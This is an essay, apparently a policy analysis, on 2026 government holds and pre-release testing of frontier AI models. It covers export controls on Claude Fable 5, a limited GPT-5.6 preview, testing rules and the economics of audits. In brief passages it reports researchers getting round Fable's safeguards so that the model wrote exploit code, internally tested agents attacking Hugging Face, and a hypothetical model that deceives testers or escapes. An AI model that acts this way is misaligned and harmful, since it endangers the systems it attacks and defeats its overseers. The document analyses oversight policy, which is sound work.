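Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence to export something. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis is doubtful. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the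 order covered foreign nationals of every country. The rules also restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers. However, the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

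The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight tested on the exploit could write it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

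If Anthropic is right, suspending Fable did little to reduce the risk, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Two researchers could have checked this before the order by spending a day running Amazon's prompts through older models. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier, that would have cost $3,200, about as much as a minute and a half of delay. If the Fox Business account is right, officials would have needed broader tests to find out what else the workaround unlocked.

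Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it had let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again four days earlier. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong".

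That verdict applied to the old safeguards as well, so it can't be why the model was too risky on June 12 and acceptable on June 30. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that issued the order, told Congress that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI but gave no results.

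At the $3 million a day assumed earlier, the 18-day hold cost $54 million. If a serious flaw would cost society $10 billion, the hold was worth it only if it cut the chance of that loss by more than about 0.5 percentage points. A government could reasonably act on a probability that small. But it would have to estimate how much danger the model added to what was already on the market, and the public evidence on that point favours Anthropic.

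### Thirteen days of limited access to GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. They did not issue a legal order. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

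By then OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month. On June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only that OpenAI had shared their names with the government. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from people who defend computer systems.

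OpenAI had already used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks against its own safeguards. At $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, the same as 11 hours of delay. CAISI then did more testing while OpenAI technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI permission to release the model. A White House official denied this and said, "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9.

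Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not list them. The government's tests may have improved the model or its safeguards, but outsiders can't tell which changes were prompted by test results, or whether a bad result would have prolonged the hold.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
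|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control letter | None, only a request |
| Period | June 12 to June 30 | June 26 to July 9 |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| Government tester | CAISI | CAISI |
| Days spent on tests | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Known changes | New classifier and three promises | "Many changes", not listed |
| Public evidence that test results ended the hold | None | None |

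The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 would have cost at most $39 million, since some customers already had the model and OpenAI might have staggered the release anyway. In both cases, the delay probably cost far more than the tests. The government also had the power to make a company wait, which most outside evaluators lack.

### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, ten days before the action against Fable. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a powerful frontier model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. An unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of hacking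 ability.

The review is voluntary, and that part of the order does not authorise any licence or preclearance requirement. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the order's procedure. Other developers also saw Anthropic lose its best product for 18 days, so they have good reason to volunteer.

In August the White House presented the details to the leading companies but did not publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies should submit versions as close to launch-ready as possible, and that the scheme seems to leave out models with downloadable weights. Testing a nearly final version keeps the results applicable to the product, but it prevents the company from starting the review months earlier on a checkpoint. If 14 days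 of launch work remain when the model is ready for submission, a 30-day review delays the launch by 16 days and costs $48 million.

The secrecy also hinders repairs, because a developer can't prepare one in advance without knowing which result would trigger a restriction. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the conditions for covering a model. Smaller companies that were not at the briefing know even less. The government has a fair reason to classify some tests, since a published list of hacking tasks might help attackers or let developers train models for them. It could still publish the time limits, the criteria for a hold and the procedure for ending one.

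Thirty days is a maximum, which protects the developer from a slow government but can also defeat the purpose of a test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations because developers could ship if CAISI missed its deadline, and because CAISI could not block a release anyway. The effectiveness of such a rule depends on the agency's staffing. If CAISI could examine only one model at a time and needed 20 days for each, and three companies submitted models on the same day, it would miss a 30-day deadline for the third by 30 days.

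### What the rules require

A minimum testing time protects auditors from pressure by the developer to finish quickly. The best-known figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the binding AI Act. According to miclchen, the code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for evaluating most systemic risks, whichever method the evaluators use. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard similarly describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for outside evaluations of substantially novel systems. Both documents allow exceptions.

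An evaluation lasting twenty business days takes four calendar weeks, so it would fit into the American 30-day review with two days left to act on the result. A company can start the evaluation earlier, so neither European nor AEF guidance requires it to postpone its launch by four weeks.

| Rule | Status | Does it require testing? | Does it require outside testing? | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
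| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Binding law with a voluntary code | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Generally, for companies that sign the code, with exceptions | 20 business days as guidance for most cases |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Sets conditions for evaluations that take place | Applies only to outside evaluations | 20 business days as guidance for novel systems |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Requires published risk assessments | No, only disclosure of outsiders' part | None |
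| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in force from the start of 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | None |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary scheme | No | Offers government testing | None; the maximum is 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | Requires a risk framework and assessments | Yearly compliance audit; continuing verification of the largest developers | None |

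SB 53's main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing a model publicly, these developers must publish a report on its catastrophic risks and on how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that no outsider had tested the model. The law may still encourage outside testing, because few companies would want to admit that, but it does not guarantee auditors any time to do it.

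The FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced on July 23, 2026, would go further. The House referred it to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three levels of duty. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report before or when it deployed a new model. Large developers would also pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verification organisation to assess their risk controls continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time.

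None of these duties sets a minimum testing time, but the bill would create a formal process for restricting a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. The government could not use any other federal power to restrict the model for risks of this kind. In a case like Fable's, officials would therefore have had to put their reasons in writing and state what the company must do to end the hold.

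The bill's fines show how hard it is to influence a launch date. Failing to publish a required report could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, a third of the daily cost of delay assumed here. A company that cared only about money might launch on time and pay the fine until the report was ready. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, which would make delaying the launch cheaper than paying the fine.

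### Waiting periods and the decision rule

Other proposals would require developers to wait before using a new model for their own work. Anna Wang has proposed a fixed waiting period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would require a wait only after a large jump in ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He combines this with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and he opposes a general pause. Anthropic's own check before using Mythos Preview internally lasted one day.

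A mandatory wait changes the cost of an audit in the decision rule. Let W be the length of the wait and A the audit's turnaround, both in days, and suppose that they start together. The developer can't use the model before day W in any case, so the audit adds delay only if it takes longer than the wait. The audit is then worth its cost if

psL − (ps + (1 − p)f)H > C + d × max(0, A − W).

If the audit finishes before the wait ends, the last term is zero and the developer pays only the fee. The table uses the original invented figures, with a 2% chance of a serious flaw, a $2 billion loss and a 5% false-alarm rate. It leaves out the cost of the wait, which the developer bears whether or not anyone tests the model.

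| Audit | Net value with no mandatory wait | Net value inside a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| One day, catches 50% of flaws | $10.6 million | $13.6 million |
| Eight days, catches 80% | $1 million | $25 million |
| Four weeks, catches 80% | −$59 million | $25 million |

If the government requires a wait, the developer should choose an audit that catches more instead of the quick one, because it no longer gains anything by hurrying the auditors. A repair that fits inside the wait also adds no delay. If this halved the cost of acting on an alarm, from $100 million to $50 million, the audits that catch 80% of flaws would each be worth $28.25 million after the fee instead of $25 million.

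At $3 million a day, however, a 60-day wait would cost $180 million and a 90-day wait $270 million. Even a perfect audit is worth only $38 million to this developer, so a company in this position would not choose to wait that long. If a serious flaw would cost society $10 billion, an audit that catches 80% of flaws justifies a wait of 51 days, still short of 60. But Amodei's proposal concerns much stronger models, which are probably riskier than an ordinary update. If the chance of a serious flaw were 4%, the same audit would justify about 104 days.

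The daily cost could also be lower than $3 million. A rule that binds every developer removes much of the fear of losing ground to competitors, at least those in the same country, and a company that can't use a model for research might still be allowed to sell it. At the 2% figure, a 60-day wait would pay for itself if each day cost society less than about $2.6 million, and a 90-day wait if each day cost less than $1.7 million. The case for waiting two or three months therefore depends on reserving the wait for large jumps in ability, because applying it to every minor update would cost far more than the tests could save.

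A mandatory wait also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the time. A company could give auditors access on day 53 of 60 and leave them a single week, so the law would have to start the waiting period when auditors receive adequate access. Once the period ends, the company is again under pressure to deploy. An auditor who finds something worrying on day 58 will need more time or someone with the authority to grant it.

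### Rushed work and regular reports

Critics of release-based requirements object that these rules schedule safety work for the worst time, when the launch is already complicated and staff are hurrying to finish. Anything that blocks the launch gets done on time even if its quality suffers, and safety researchers waste effort doing in a week what they could do better in a month. GPT-4o, which was tested in a single rushed week, fits this description. Release-based rules also encourage people to overlook the dangers of internal use, and they never apply to a model that the company keeps for itself.

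The alternative is to report at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, on all of a company's models, including unreleased ones that are much more capable than its products. Researchers could then work at a steady pace, and no launch would depend on the report. Existing and proposed laws include parts of this approach. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including those used internally.

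Regular reporting relies on evidence from one model to judge the next. If companies begin using models at random times, a quarterly report comes an average of 45 days later. Suppose a flaw does $5 million of reversible damage a day. Over 45 days, it would do $225 million of damage. If the chance of such a flaw is 2%, the expected loss is $4.5 million, compared with $84 million for a guaranteed four-week delay. The critics are clearly right about reversible harms.

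Regular reports come too late for irreversible harms. Supporters of regular reporting accept this and propose a safety margin, with a company's protections already good enough for the models it might train in the next six months or so. That works if abilities grow steadily, but it is a weaker defence in 2026, when developers have been surprised by how much a new model could do, as Anthropic was with the early versions of Mythos Preview. A minimum testing period also partly addresses the complaint about haste. Staff rush to meet a deadline because finishing sooner lets the company launch sooner, which a mandatory wait prevents. It makes sense to use regular reports for most risks and reserve fixed waits for the few models that could do permanent damage.

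### The gap between internal and public models

Even a well-run test can do harm if it delays only the public release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues this about both of the June holds. During the delay, the developer keeps using its model to build a stronger one. If the first model has bad goals, it may pass them on to its successor, which may be able to deceive the testers or escape by the time anyone tests it for release. In that case, the most important decision was the earlier one to let the first model do the company's research.

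A longer gap has other drawbacks, according to the essay. Politicians and the public see only old models, so they underestimate what AI can do and react late. A few people inside one company have abilities that nobody else has. Outside researchers can't study the newest models or use them to improve safety. The essay therefore tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

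Events that summer support part of this. GPT-5.6's limited preview kept the model from most customers for 13 days. During those weeks, agents that OpenAI was testing internally, including some running on an unreleased research model, were attacking Hugging Face. A hold on the public release could not stop those attacks, because the agents were running in internal tests.

The main reply is that if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, each day of public access creates a risk that internal use by vetted staff does not. The essay concedes that delay probably reduces this risk in the short term, but doubts that it does so over several years, because defenders also need experience with strong models. It adds that competitors can use a public model, or train on its output, to speed up their own research, which may be the largest drawback of public release. A delay may therefore slow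 the overall race even as it widens the gap.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to proposals that cover internal use. Wang's fixed period and Amodei's 60 to 90 days would hold back the developer's own research, where the essay places most of the danger. The August review may too. According to Nolan, submitted models would be kept in high-security environments during the 30 days, and companies would limit their employees' access.

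A waiting period for internal use is harder to enforce than a ban on sales, because outsiders can't easily see what a company's servers are doing. The law also has to define "use", since engineers must run a model to test it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a law that prohibits internal use for 60 days but permits unlimited testing would still allow that attack. The waiting period therefore has to include rules on how securely the company tests the model, as well as when ordinary work may begin.

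### Assurance levels and who pays the auditor

A minimum number of days is a poor measure of how deeply auditors look. Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier companies defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe that depth. At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At AAL-4, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

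Continuous audits suit companies that change their models often. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. An auditor who visited once a year might see only one of these before its release. A permanent auditor could start with a checkpoint, follow the model through training and need only a few days with the final version. At an assumed $5 million a year, continuous oversight would cost as much as 40 hours of delay, so it would pay for itself by saving the developer two days a year across all its launches.

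The longer an auditor stays with a client, the more it depends on that client, which usually pays for the audit. An auditor who wants to keep a contract has a reason to soften bad news, as does an evaluator who relies on a company for access. Payment that doesn't depend on the result helps only with the current audit, because the company can still hire someone friendlier next year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a developer pay its compliance auditor but bar either from holding a financial interest in the other. The bill would also require verifiers to disclose their funding and allow the government to revoke their licences.

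The licence could matter more than the rules on ownership. A verifier would lose it if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. Suppose that reporting an alarm gives an auditor a 30% chance of losing a contract worth $5 million, an expected loss of $1.5 million. About a quarter of alarms are correct in the original example. If half of the real flaws later become public, and the licence is worth $20 million in future income, suppressing the alarm costs the auditor $2.5 million on average. Reporting it is then better for the auditor by only $1 million, and would be worse if fewer than 30% of the real flaws became public.

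Government testers don't need to win a contract. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But government testers can still come to rely on the companies in other ways. For example, as part of the settlement over Fable, Anthropic promised the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, along with staff to work beside the government's evaluators.

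Officials also have their own interests. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That history makes it harder for outsiders to trust a hold when nobody has published the evidence for it. A fee on all large developers could pay for testing without letting any of them choose its auditor, and an agency with published criteria could assign the work. If five developers each paid $5 million a year, the fee would raise $25 million annually, less than half of what Anthropic's 18 days cost on the figures used here.
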